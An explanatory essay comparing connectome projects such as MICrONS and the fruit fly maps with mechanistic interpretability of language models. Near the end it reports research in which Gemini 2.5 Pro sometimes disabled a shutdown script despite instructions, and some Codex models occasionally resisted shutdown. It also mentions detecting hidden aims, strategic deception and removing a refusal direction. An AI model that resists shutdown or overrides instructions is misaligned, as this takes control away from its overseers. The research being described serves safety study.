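# Large-scale brain mapping projects and their lessons for scaling interpretability

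## What brain maps and maps of language models contain

Large-scale brain mapping tries to record the parts of a nervous system, their connections or their activity as completely as instruments allow. It usually happens in programmes where many laboratories share a budget or a set of methods. Governments and foundations have spent billions of dollars on such programmes since 2013, when the European Union's Human Brain Project and the United States' BRAIN Initiative began. Existing wiring maps cover the whole brains of a few small animals, including a roundworm and the fruit fly, and small pieces of mouse and human brain.

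Mechanistic interpretability, which has a task similar to brain mapping, tries to explain a trained artificial network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Its researchers now study frontier models, the most capable current language models, which contain billions of adjustable numbers. Neuroscience started earlier, so anyone planning similar work on artificial networks can examine the results of its programmes.

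### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branched fibres, its dendrites, and sends signals along another fibre, its axon. The signal it sends is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. When the spike reaches a synapse, the junction between the axon and another cell, it triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Depending on the chemical and the receiving neuron's receptors, that neuron becomes more likely to spike (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). A synapse therefore has a sign, and it also has a strength, which learning changes. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) points out that one neuron can have thousands of partners, many of them far away.

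Some signals bypass synapses. Gap junctions join neighbouring cells directly, and neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through the surrounding fluid and change how whole circuits respond.

Researchers map the brain mainly by tracing its wiring, sorting its cells into types, recording its activity, or simulating it.

### How a wiring map comes about

A wiring map, or connectome, shows the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Neurons' fibres are too thin for ordinary light microscopes, so most teams use electron microscopes. Some cut the tissue into slices and then image each one. Others image the exposed face of a block, shave off the top layer and repeat.

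The MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex by slicing the tissue and imaging the slices. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. An automated cutter produced 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, over 12 days. People watched it in shifts around the clock so they could stop it before it ruined several slices in a row. Five automated electron microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

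Next, software stitched the images of each slice together and aligned every slice with its neighbours. Folds and cracks in the tissue made this hard, and large folds were the main cause of later tracing errors. Neural networks then traced each cell through the stack of slices and marked 524 million synapses. Checked against a hand-labelled sample, about 4 percent of the marked synapses were false, and the networks missed about 11 percent of the real ones.

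The software also makes two kinds of tracing error that matter more than a missed synapse. It can break one neuron into fragments or fuse two neurons into one. Most of the human labour goes into proofreading, which means finding and correcting these errors. In MICrONS, the automated tracing was good for dendrites but not for thin axons, and extending the axons was the slowest job. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, and an axon needs roughly 100 to 1,000 edits, so a single axon can take from a day to more than two weeks. By September 2024 the project had made just over a million edits, but only 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons that the software had separated into individual cells had proofread axons, some more complete than others. The map of this tissue is therefore dense and fairly reliable for each cell's inputs, but much patchier for its outputs.

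In September 2026 a consortium published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour at 44 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron at 1,800 working hours a year. The first roundworm connectome covered only some 300 neurons but took a decade by Jain and Lichtman's account, or more than 15 years according to Quanta Magazine's *New Brain Maps Can Predict Behaviors* (2021), because people drew the connections by hand on printed images.

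Scale remains a problem in mapping the brains of larger animals. A cubic millimetre is far less than 1 percent of a mouse brain and about a millionth of a human brain.

Even a perfect tracing of a circuit would leave out much of what determines its behaviour. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen (2021) explain in *A connectome is not enough* that electron microscopy does not identify a synapse's neurotransmitter or receptors, so the sign, strength and timing of each connection remain unknown. Gap junctions are hard to see in the usual preparations, and neuromodulators do not appear as connections.

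FlyWire, the consortium that mapped a female fly's brain, has since narrowed part of that gap by listing a dominant neurotransmitter for most of the brain's neurons. The transmitter often allows a good guess at whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets, but it is still a guess because the effect also depends on the receptors, which the images do not reveal. Scheffer and Meinertzhagen give the example of T5, a fly neuron that detects motion in one direction and needs its inputs to act differently at the two ends of its dendrite. Its main inputs all appear to use the same transmitter, so the difference probably lies in the receptors.

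### Cell types, activity and simulation

A cell census tries to list all the cell types in a brain and where they lie. Its main tool is RNA sequencing. Every cell in an animal carries nearly the same DNA but uses only some of its genes, which it copies into RNA. Researchers separate the cells, attach a molecular tag to each cell's RNA, sequence it and group cells with similar patterns of gene activity. Other methods measure gene activity in intact slices of tissue, which preserves each cell's position. Researchers also group cells by shape, electrical behaviour or connections, and the male fly map's 11,710 types are classes of neuron that they can identify again in other flies. Bae and colleagues report that connections can separate types that look alike under the microscope.

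Activity maps record what neurons do while the animal is alive, and most use one of two methods. In calcium imaging, the neurons contain a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does during spikes, and a microscope films the glow. The MICrONS team filmed an estimated 75,909 neurons this way before slicing the tissue. The mouse stood on a treadmill with its head held still and watched about 84 minutes of video in each of 14 sessions. Calcium imaging records many cells at once, but the glow changes more slowly than the spikes, and software has to infer the spikes from it. It also records only cells that make the protein, which in this mouse were excitatory neurons, so the activity record contains no inhibitory cells.

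Neuropixels probes measure spikes directly. Each probe is a silicon needle, thinner than a human hair, with hundreds of electrical contacts along its length. Researchers insert it so that it spans several brain regions, and software uses the shape and position of each recorded spike to assign it to a neuron. The timing is precise to about a millisecond, but a probe detects only the neurons close to its track.

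Functional connectomics combines activity and wiring data from the same neurons. Researchers must find each filmed cell again in the electron microscope images, using blood vessels and cell bodies as landmarks. Automated matching in MICrONS agreed with human experts about 83 percent of the time, and 90 percent once the team dropped roughly the least certain third of the matches.

A simulation is a model that produces its own activity. One kind starts from biology, with equations for each neuron and connection. Jain and Lichtman stress that a wiring diagram is not enough to build this kind, because the modeller also needs synaptic strengths and the electrical properties of each cell, and has to measure, assume or fit them. Another kind, the digital twin, is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict how the recorded neurons would respond to new stimuli. It needs a lot of activity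 data but no wiring diagram.

### The main programmes

The largest programmes had different aims, and their sizes are not directly comparable. The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative funded many separate lines of work, while the others each built one main dataset or a few related ones. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) released a first version of their male fly results in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* 11 months before the final publication.

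| Programme | Start | Sponsor or lead institutions | Object mapped | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | 2013 | European Commission | Human brain, with simulation as the original goal | About 86 billion neurons in the target; no complete map |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2013 | US government, chiefly the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Tools, cell types, wiring and activity in several species | Many separate grants |
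| MICrONS | 2016 | IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency | Activity and wiring in one mouse's visual cortex | About 1 cubic millimetre; more than 200,000 cells; 524 million detected synapses |
| International Brain Laboratory | 2017 | Wellcome and the Simons Foundation | Activity across the mouse brain during one decision task | Hundreds of thousands of recorded neurons |
| FlyWire | 2019 (proofreading) | NIH, Wellcome, the UK Medical Research Council and others | Wiring of a female fly's brain | 139,255 neurons; more than 50 million synapses |
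| Male fly connectome | 2025 (first release) | Janelia Research Campus, Cambridge, MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, Google Research | Wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord | 166,700 neurons |

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and calculates which token is likely to come next. A token is a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

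Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. If "baseball" appears earlier in a sentence, attention can shift the vector for "bat" towards sport and away from animals. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each position separately.

Each part computes a result and adds it to the vector rather than replacing it, so a running sum passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. It is the main channel between layers, and a late layer can use what a much earlier layer added.

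An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part. In the simplest version it computes

a = f(w · x + b)

where x is the vector from the residual stream, w and b are numbers fixed during training, and f is a simple function such as "replace negative values with zero". The result a is the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies a by another fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream. The fixed numbers are the model's weights. Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations change with every token.

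Many MLP neurons do not stand for a single concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to represent the first network's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one concept. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

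An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal parts of a model influenced which others on the way to one output, whereas a dictionary only lists the parts. If a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, and those leading to "Austin". Researchers can then suppress the Texas features and see whether the answer changes.

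### Where the two kinds of map correspond

The two fields share some vocabulary, partly because artificial networks borrowed it from biology, and this can mislead. The clearest mismatch is in what they know about connections. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare a connectome to a list of which weights are not zero, which doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. Researchers studying a model have all its weights from the start. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah points out that they can also record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, and that different laboratories can study the same network.

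| In a brain | Nearest counterpart in a model | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | MLP neuron | A brain cell fires spikes over time and responds to many chemicals; an MLP neuron yields one number per token |
| Synapse on a wiring map | Weight | The map lacks strengths and often signs; researchers know every weight exactly |
| Spikes or calcium signal | Activation | Brain recordings are noisy and cover some of the cells; software can log every activation |
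| Long-range axons | Residual stream | An axon reaches particular targets; every later layer has access to the residual stream |
| Cell type | SAE feature | A type is a group of physical cells; a feature is a pattern across many neurons, and it depends on how researchers trained the SAE |
| Individual animal | Copy of a model | Copies are identical; even genetically identical worms differ in their wiring |

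Better access to models has not been enough to explain them. Keller and Eisenmann note that researchers understand the hardware and the algorithm very well but still fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its design, objective and training data. Similarly, the roundworm's wiring diagram has been available since the 1980s, yet Jain and Lichtman concede that researchers still have no grand synthesis of its genes, development, wiring and behaviour.

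## The view that a complete map should come first

Supporters of a map-first strategy want to collect a complete, general-purpose dataset before anyone decides which questions it should answer. They argue that researchers cannot settle many questions about circuits without such a map, and cannot tell in advance which questions those will be. They do not claim that a wiring diagram explains an animal, and the roundworm's plainly has not done so.

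Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at MIT, took this case to the public. Zuckerman (2010), in *TEDGlobal*, reports a talk in which Seung asked the audience to cheer that they were more than their genes, and then offered the alternative "I am my connectome". Seung estimated that the human connectome holds more than a million times as much information as the genome. According to MIT News, Seung also thought that the connectome shapes a person even more than the genome does, and that mapping even a small piece of brain would teach researchers a lot. Scientific American's *The Age of Connectome* describes Seung's practical goal as automated systems that produce a complete circuit diagram from brain tissue. At the time, a finished map of the fruit fly would have far exceeded most people's hopes.

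### The arguments for mapping everything

Researchers who choose which parts of a circuit to study tend to choose parts that fit a theory they already hold. Jain and Lichtman give the example of Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the anatomist whose drawings of neurons helped to found neuroscience. Cajal drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he was illustrating, whereas a connectome is meant to include all of them. Jain and Lichtman admit that including everything makes a single pathway harder to pick out.

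Moritz Helmstaedter, who maps neural wiring, pressed the same point in a 2016 debate with Anthony Movshon, a critic of the approach. He asked how Movshon could know the right level of detail, or know that neurons and connections were not required. Movshon replied, according to live posts from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that Beethoven does not depend on the exact vibration of every bow on every string. That answer is fair when the higher-level pattern is already known, as it is with a piece of music, but nobody knows that pattern for most brain circuits.

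A complete map can also show that a connection does not exist. Suppose a team records from 50 neurons in a region and finds no link between two cell types. The link may run through cells the team did not record. A team that has traced every neuron in the region can check all the partners of both types and rule the link out, within the error rate of the tracing. Small tissue samples are a poor substitute because circuits extend over long distances. The synapses that define those circuits are microscopic, so Morgan and Lichtman (2017), in *Digital tissue and what it may reveal about the brain*, argue for imaging large volumes finely enough to resolve synapses.

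The cost of a complete map is easier to justify if many laboratories use it. Tracing a single pathway does little for a colleague with a different question, but a whole-brain map can serve both researchers. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) contrasts having such a map with the decades that fly researchers have spent identifying and testing circuits one by one.

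Supporters also expect the cost per neuron to fall, as the cost per letter of DNA did. Washington University's *Failing to imagine the consequences of the Human Genome Project* recalls that many biologists opposed the project at first. They called it too expensive, doubted the technology and expected data that nobody could interpret. *A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* (2019) compares those doubts with current ones about connectomics, and credits the genome project with dramatic advances in sequencing.

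Wiring maps have followed part of the same course. Jain and Lichtman report that researchers completed eight worm connectomes in two years, about forty times faster than the first. But the worm is the easiest case. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a proposal to map a whole mouse brain, says that if the worm's connectome were the width of an airplane seat, the mouse's would stretch from Boston to Lisbon. Critics of the proposal repeat this comparison in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021).

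Some defenders ask for patience. *Of what use is connectomics?* borrows a reply attributed to Benjamin Franklin, who was asked what use a new science was and responded by asking what use a newborn child is. The same reply could also defend a science that later came to nothing. The uses people have found for finished maps are better evidence, and the map of the adult fruit fly brain now provides some.

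### What researchers have done with the fly maps

FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain took about five years of proofreading, from 2019 to its publication in *Nature* in October 2024. Dozens of laboratories took part, according to IFLScience's *World's first Google Maps for an entire brain is here*. In the same article, Anita Devineni says that a complete fly connectome had seemed out of reach only a few years earlier. The FlyWire community has since attached more than 100,000 labels to the cells, and other teams have built simulations based on fly wiring.

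The male map came out of a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus, described in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). By 2020, the partnership had produced a verified map of half a female brain, with 25,000 neurons. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, researchers cut the male's nervous system into 66 pieces, which seven microscopes imaged over 13 months. This was in addition to the 44 person-years of proofreading. Because the brain and nerve cord are still joined at the neck, researchers can trace a path from the eyes to the legs in one animal.

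Anyone can download the data. Three companion papers, published the same day as the map, used it to study vision, taste and social behaviour. The map's builders wrote at least one of these, the taste paper, so that paper is weak evidence of demand from other researchers.

The comparison between the sexes is a better example of reuse. FlyWire's proofreaders mapped one female, and nobody could tell from that map which of its neurons a male would lack. The team that mapped the male then matched the two brains cell type by cell type. Their final paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026), counts 8,069 types that are the same in both sexes, 138 that both sexes have in different forms, 289 that only the male has and 71 that only the female has. The neurons that differ make up just under 5 percent of the male brain and less than 3 percent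 of the female. They connect to many other neurons, however, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology puts the share of neurons with wiring differences at 12 percent in the male and 4 percent in the female. Sensory and motor neurons are mostly alike in both sexes, and the differences are concentrated between them, in regions associated with decisions.

The neuron type vpoEN shows how such a difference can work. It responds to the male's courtship song and has much the same shape in both sexes. In females it connects to a neuron that allows mating by opening the vaginal plate. Males lack that neuron, and Berg and colleagues found that vpoEN cells in males connect instead to a member of a male-only group of neurons that promotes courtship and aggression. The same sound therefore reaches different circuits in males and females, which can be seen only by comparing maps of both.

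The comparison also supports the argument about not knowing where to look. Earlier studies had searched for sex differences almost entirely among neurons that use one of two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*. In their 2025 preprint, Berg and colleagues found no sign of either gene in 39 percent of the central-brain neurons that take different forms in the two sexes. Incomplete gene data probably explain some of that, but not all of it. They also found no match in the existing literature for 37 percent of the cell types that are specific to one sex or differ between the sexes.

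A neuron is male-specific if the female brain contains nothing like it, and one case shows how a partial map could mislead. FlyWire's female has one neuron of a certain visual type on each side of the brain. When researchers had mapped only the male's right optic lobe, the region behind the right eye, they could not find that neuron, and its absence could have passed for a sex difference. They found it when they mapped the left lobe. Berg and colleagues suspect a developmental error on the right. They estimate that such errors affect fewer than 1 percent of neurons on each side, so a type should almost never be missing from both. By chance, about three pairs of neurons in the central brain would be missing from both sides, compared with the more than 1,000 male-specific neurons they found.

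The maps are more complete for cells than for connections, though. In the preprint, 98.9 percent of the neuron nuclei that the software detected belong to a proofread neuron, but only 40.1 percent of the synaptic connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. When the team compared the sexes, it also ignored connections between cell types if they had fewer than 8 synapses in the male or 11 in the female. The maps can support a claim that a cell type or a strong connection is absent, but not a claim that a weak connection is absent.

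Software also cannot do the comparison unaided. A statistical test flagged 11 percent of the connections between shared cell types as different in the two sexes. Experts then reviewed the 500 types that came up most often and reclassified fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from tracing faults or inconsistent definitions of cell types. In the smell system, one general difference between male and female disappeared when the team added the half-brain map from 2020, because FlyWire was the outlier, very likely for technical reasons. The headline figures are also not stable. The preprint put the share of central-brain neurons with sex differences, direct or through their wiring, at 18 percent for the male and 8 percent for the female.

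More maps should help distinguish sex differences from individual variation. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord now exists too. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that researchers who analyzed this map found that many local modules share control of walking and flying, whereas earlier theories had assumed a central command.

### The same case for language models

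*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode. The argument for mapping brains that matters most here is that only a complete map can show that something is absent. A developer who wants to know that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its users can't establish this by examining only some of the model's parts.

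In the early 2020s Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, hoped that researchers could list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. This idea became known as enumerative safety. The method for finding features had at first worked only on a very small model, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling Monosemanticity* a major concern that it would not scale to state-of-the-art ones. Eight months after the first result, they reported success with a much larger model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has expressed a related hope that developers might look inside models to block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has.

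For this to work, the list has to include every feature, the descriptions have to be right, and the danger has to be visible in single features. The last condition is doubtful, because a model needs some concept of deception just to follow a spy novel. Finding a feature for deception would not show that the model deceives anyone, so researchers would still have to work out how the model uses it.

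A newer argument for exhaustive description is that AI agents have made it practical. Mapping the male fly's brain took half an hour of human work per neuron. At that rate, a dictionary of a million features would keep 100 people busy for nearly three years. Agents can look at the text that activates a feature, propose a description and test it on new text, and thousands of them can work at once. Jain and Lichtman make a similar argument about brains and want AI to interpret the wiring as well as trace it. Agents do make it practical to work through a long list of features, but their work does not reveal what the list has left out.

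### How far the genome comparison holds

The obvious objection to the genome comparison is that the Human Genome Project had a clear endpoint. A genome is a finite sequence written in four known letters, and researchers can measure how much of it they have read. BioCentury's *Big brain science* contrasted this endpoint with the unclear outcome of an early proposal to map the activity of the human brain.

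Brette goes further in *Connectomics bashing (III)*, pointing out that even a finished genome did not tell biologists what genes do. They learn that by disabling a gene and observing the organism, or by comparing individuals who carry different versions. Brette expects connectomes to be harder to use than genomes. Synapses vary continuously in strength, so researchers can measure them only approximately. Researchers can find the same gene in another individual, but Brette sees no equivalent unit in the wiring. They also have to kill the animal to map it, so they cannot change a connection and observe the effect.

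There is a good reply to much of this for the fly, where the cell type can play the role of the gene. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 percent of the male fly's neurons to types in earlier maps, and the definitions are becoming more stable. When researchers first matched FlyWire to the half-brain map, they had to revise over 44 percent of cell types, whereas the male map led to revisions for about 4 percent of FlyWire's neurons. The first figure counts types and the second counts neurons, so they give only a rough measure of the improvement. Because the types recur across flies, researchers can use genetic tools to target the same type in living flies and test hypotheses drawn from the map, so it matters less that the mapped fly is dead. The count of nuclei also gives researchers a way to tell when the map is complete.

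Brette accepted that such matching might work close to the sense organs and muscles, but doubted that it would work in the mammalian cortex. Fly maps cannot settle that question or refute the point about function, which most defenders concede. Defenders use the genome comparison to argue that a map is valuable as a reference that experimenters consult before they decide what to test.

Unlike a brain, a language model is already written down as a finite string of weights, and researchers can change any of them and run the model again. The difficulty is in counting its features. Proofreaders can check their list of a fly's neurons against its fixed number of nuclei, but researchers choose the size of a feature dictionary before training. Without an independent count, nobody can tell whether a list of features is complete, and enumerative safety depends on knowing that it is.

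## The view that a question should come first

Supporters of a question-first strategy choose a question or hypothesis, then collect only the data that can settle it. Most of them object to the order of work rather than to maps themselves, because a team that starts by collecting everything cannot tell which details matter or when it has enough.

### Finding the bottleneck before scaling up

The French neuroscientist Yves Frégnac made this case in *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience*, published in *Science* in 2017, when several international programmes were considering a full simulation of the human brain within a decade or two. In the abstract of a talk at LabEx CORTEX, a research network in Lyon, he asked whether industrial data collection and new AI algorithms were the soundest way to understand the brain, and whether any scientific consensus supported a roadmap.

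*"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences* (Frégnac, 2018) concludes that researchers should identify the bottlenecks first and explore several theory-driven routes in parallel. The argument rests on three premises. The first, as summarised in *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master* (Ben-Ari, 2017), is that very large programmes drain money from other approaches without guaranteeing a breakthrough. The second is that neuroscientists disagree about what is holding them back. The third, which Frégnac's critics could dispute, is that a large programme commits itself early to one method. If all three hold, a programme that scales up too soon will probably scale up the wrong thing.

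The premise about money is hard to verify, since nobody knows whether small laboratories would have received the funds otherwise. The premise about disagreement can also support mapping, because if nobody knows what the bottleneck is, it could be the lack of a map. The argument works best against programmes with a vague goal, which was Edvard Moser's complaint about the Human Brain Project. Moser, a Nobel laureate who signed a 2014 open letter against the project, saw its major flaw as starting a huge simulation without clear hypotheses, according to Nautilus' *The Big Problem With Big Science Ventures*.

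### Behaviour before mechanism

John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, makes the complaint more bluntly in Pocket's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners*. "People think technology + big data + machine learning = science," he says, adding that it isn't. The full argument is in a 2017 paper by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*.

This view builds on the work of David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels of understanding a system: the problem it solves, the rules it follows to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out the rules. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. Someone who knows that birds fly by flapping can ask what feathers contribute, but someone who has only a feather is unlikely to discover that flight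 exists.

Krakauer and colleagues argue from three premises:

1. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce different behaviours.
2. Nobody knows in advance which level of brain organisation matters for a given behaviour.
3. If an animal stops doing something when researchers silence certain neurons, they have found a cause, but they still don't know what those neurons compute.

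Proponents of this view conclude that researchers should usually work out what steps a behaviour requires before looking for those steps in the brain.

Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right ear. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way to turn that difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of detector cells, and each detector fires only if both signals arrive together. If the left ear's signal starts first, the two signals coincide at a detector that the left signal takes longer to reach. The position of the active detector indicates where the sound came from. Researchers who knew what to look for later found delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings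 and anatomy alone would have led researchers to this mechanism.

In another example, the wrong stimulus hid a circuit. Weakly electric fish find prey in the dark by sensing distortions in the electric field they generate. Researchers used to study this sense by distorting the field across the whole fish, but prey distort only a small patch of it. The fish interpret wide distortions as communication. Other researchers then tracked hunting fish and calculated the signals that reached the brain. Experiments with small distortions revealed a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats the two kinds of signal differently. Even a complete recording of the hindbrain during the earlier experiments would not have shown how it responds to prey.

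Parkinson's disease illustrates the third premise. The loss of dopamine causes patients to move slowly, and medication that raises dopamine partly reverses this. Neither fact explains why less dopamine slows movement. Experiments on patients' movements suggested that they had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast, as if they had become more averse to effort. Researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of movement, and suppressing those cells reduced that vigour.

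Krakauer and colleagues selected these success stories, which leave out the behavioural theories that led nowhere. Sound localisation also shows that researchers can analyse a problem well without revealing the mechanism. Gerbils solve the same problem as owls with a different algorithm, and researchers had to examine the gerbil's nervous system to find that out. A question can also limit what researchers look for, as it did in the early studies of sex differences in flies. Krakauer and colleagues want work on circuits to continue, with behavioural work supplying the explanation and interventions on neurons testing the causes it proposes.

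### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

Small nervous systems are a good test of what a wiring diagram can explain, because some of their diagrams have existed for decades. Researchers used the roundworm's diagram almost at once to study how the worm responds to light touch. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and speeds up after a touch on the tail. Guided by the diagram, researchers killed candidate neurons with a laser and watched which worms stopped responding. By 2013, researchers had assigned a function to more than 60 percent of the worm's neuron types through experiments on this and other behaviours.

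The diagram was a much poorer guide to which connections matter. The touch neurons in the tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential for the response, and the touch neurons connect to it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touches on the head, the key link consists of 2 of the 58 synapses. A researcher who selected the connections with the most synapses would have chosen the wrong ones, and early guesses about how information flows through the diagram were largely incorrect. The cut-off for weak connections in the comparison of male and female flies would have removed both links, although fly neurons generally make many more synapses than worm neurons.

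One circuit can also do several things. A cluster of about 27 neurons in the crab produces two stomach rhythms, one continuous and one intermittent. Some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other, so the boundary between the two circuits moves. Neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse in the cluster. Depending on which neuromodulators are present, a synapse that is visible under the microscope may have no effect, or a neuron that fires steadily may start to fire in bursts.

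The behavior of even two neurons can be impossible to predict from their wiring alone. In one experiment, researchers linked two crab neurons that have no natural connection through a computer that imitated synapses. The cells took turns firing. Without changing the wiring, the researchers could greatly change the speed of this rhythm by adjusting the strength of the artificial synapses or a single electrical current in the cells.

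The same wiring can produce different behaviour when neuromodulators or the cells' electrical properties change, and a wiring diagram records neither. A full account of a circuit needs the diagram, because it shows which routes exist, but the diagram alone is not enough.

This argument shows that the map is insufficient, but not that the question should come first. Researchers mapped the worm's nervous system when they knew almost nothing about what its neurons did, and then used the map to decide where to aim the laser.

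Mapmakers can also add some of the missing information. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of the worm's "wireless" signalling by neuropeptides, a large family of neuromodulators. The map combines data on anatomy and gene activity with tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. It shows which signals are possible, but researchers still need recordings to know which are active at a given moment. The Simons Foundation (2022) describes groups that now start from specific hypotheses and test them by combining large anatomical and activity datasets collected for mapping.

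### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Interpretability researchers have better access to their networks than biologists have to brains, but both have to decide which details matter. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why.

The team believes that researchers easily fool themselves about their progress, that complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach, and that partial understanding has already proved useful. It wants results within about ten years, and especially values work that would be useful if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, arrives in two to five years. It therefore concludes that most additional researchers who share its goals should work on problems that matter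 for safety and measure their progress with proxy tasks.

A proxy task is an objective test whose result shows whether a method brings researchers closer to their real goal, which the team calls the North Star. Suppose the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems. Researchers can train a hidden aim into a current model and ask colleagues who don't know the aim to discover it. If success wouldn't make them more confident that they could find a real hidden aim, they need a different task. A proxy task can also test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who thinks that a certain direction in a model's activations controls refusals can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests, then remove it and check.

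Proxy tasks can mislead too. In one hidden-aim experiment, the researchers had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool could help them a lot. A lie detector might score perfectly by recognising statements such as "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends that researchers regularly look for ways that success at a task could fail to reflect progress towards the real goal.

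There is good evidence for the premise about self-deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. A mapping project could do this too, so the argument supports testing more than any particular order of work.

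The DeepMind team also advises researchers to try simple methods first and build something more complex only if these fail. Such methods include changing the prompt, reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, training a probe (a simple classifier that detects a concept from activations), and steering the model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour.

One of the team's own investigations shows the appeal of starting with a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown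 took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer instruction.

### A year of work on sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and its account of that year is the best evidence it offers for proxy tasks. In a common version, an SAE learns by minimising

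|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x is the original vector of activations, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ determines how heavily the training penalises the use of many features. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards sparsity. Researchers can compare SAEs by how much accuracy they achieve at a given level of sparsity.

The team found designs that improved this trade-off and showed that SAEs still worked on much larger models. But it had no way to tell from a better score what an SAE could do. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, though nobody expected one. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of the year.

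The researchers learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on data unlike its training data, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust. That prediction mostly failed. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions a partial exception, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, although they did worse than those methods on English-only data.

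SAEs did well when researchers did not know what they were looking for. For instance, researchers used them to find internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these signals could make a model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise decline, or decline a simple question. Nanda concludes that SAEs are good for suggesting hypotheses but work less well than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The team gave SAEs a lower priority because they were not useful enough to justify the field's investment.

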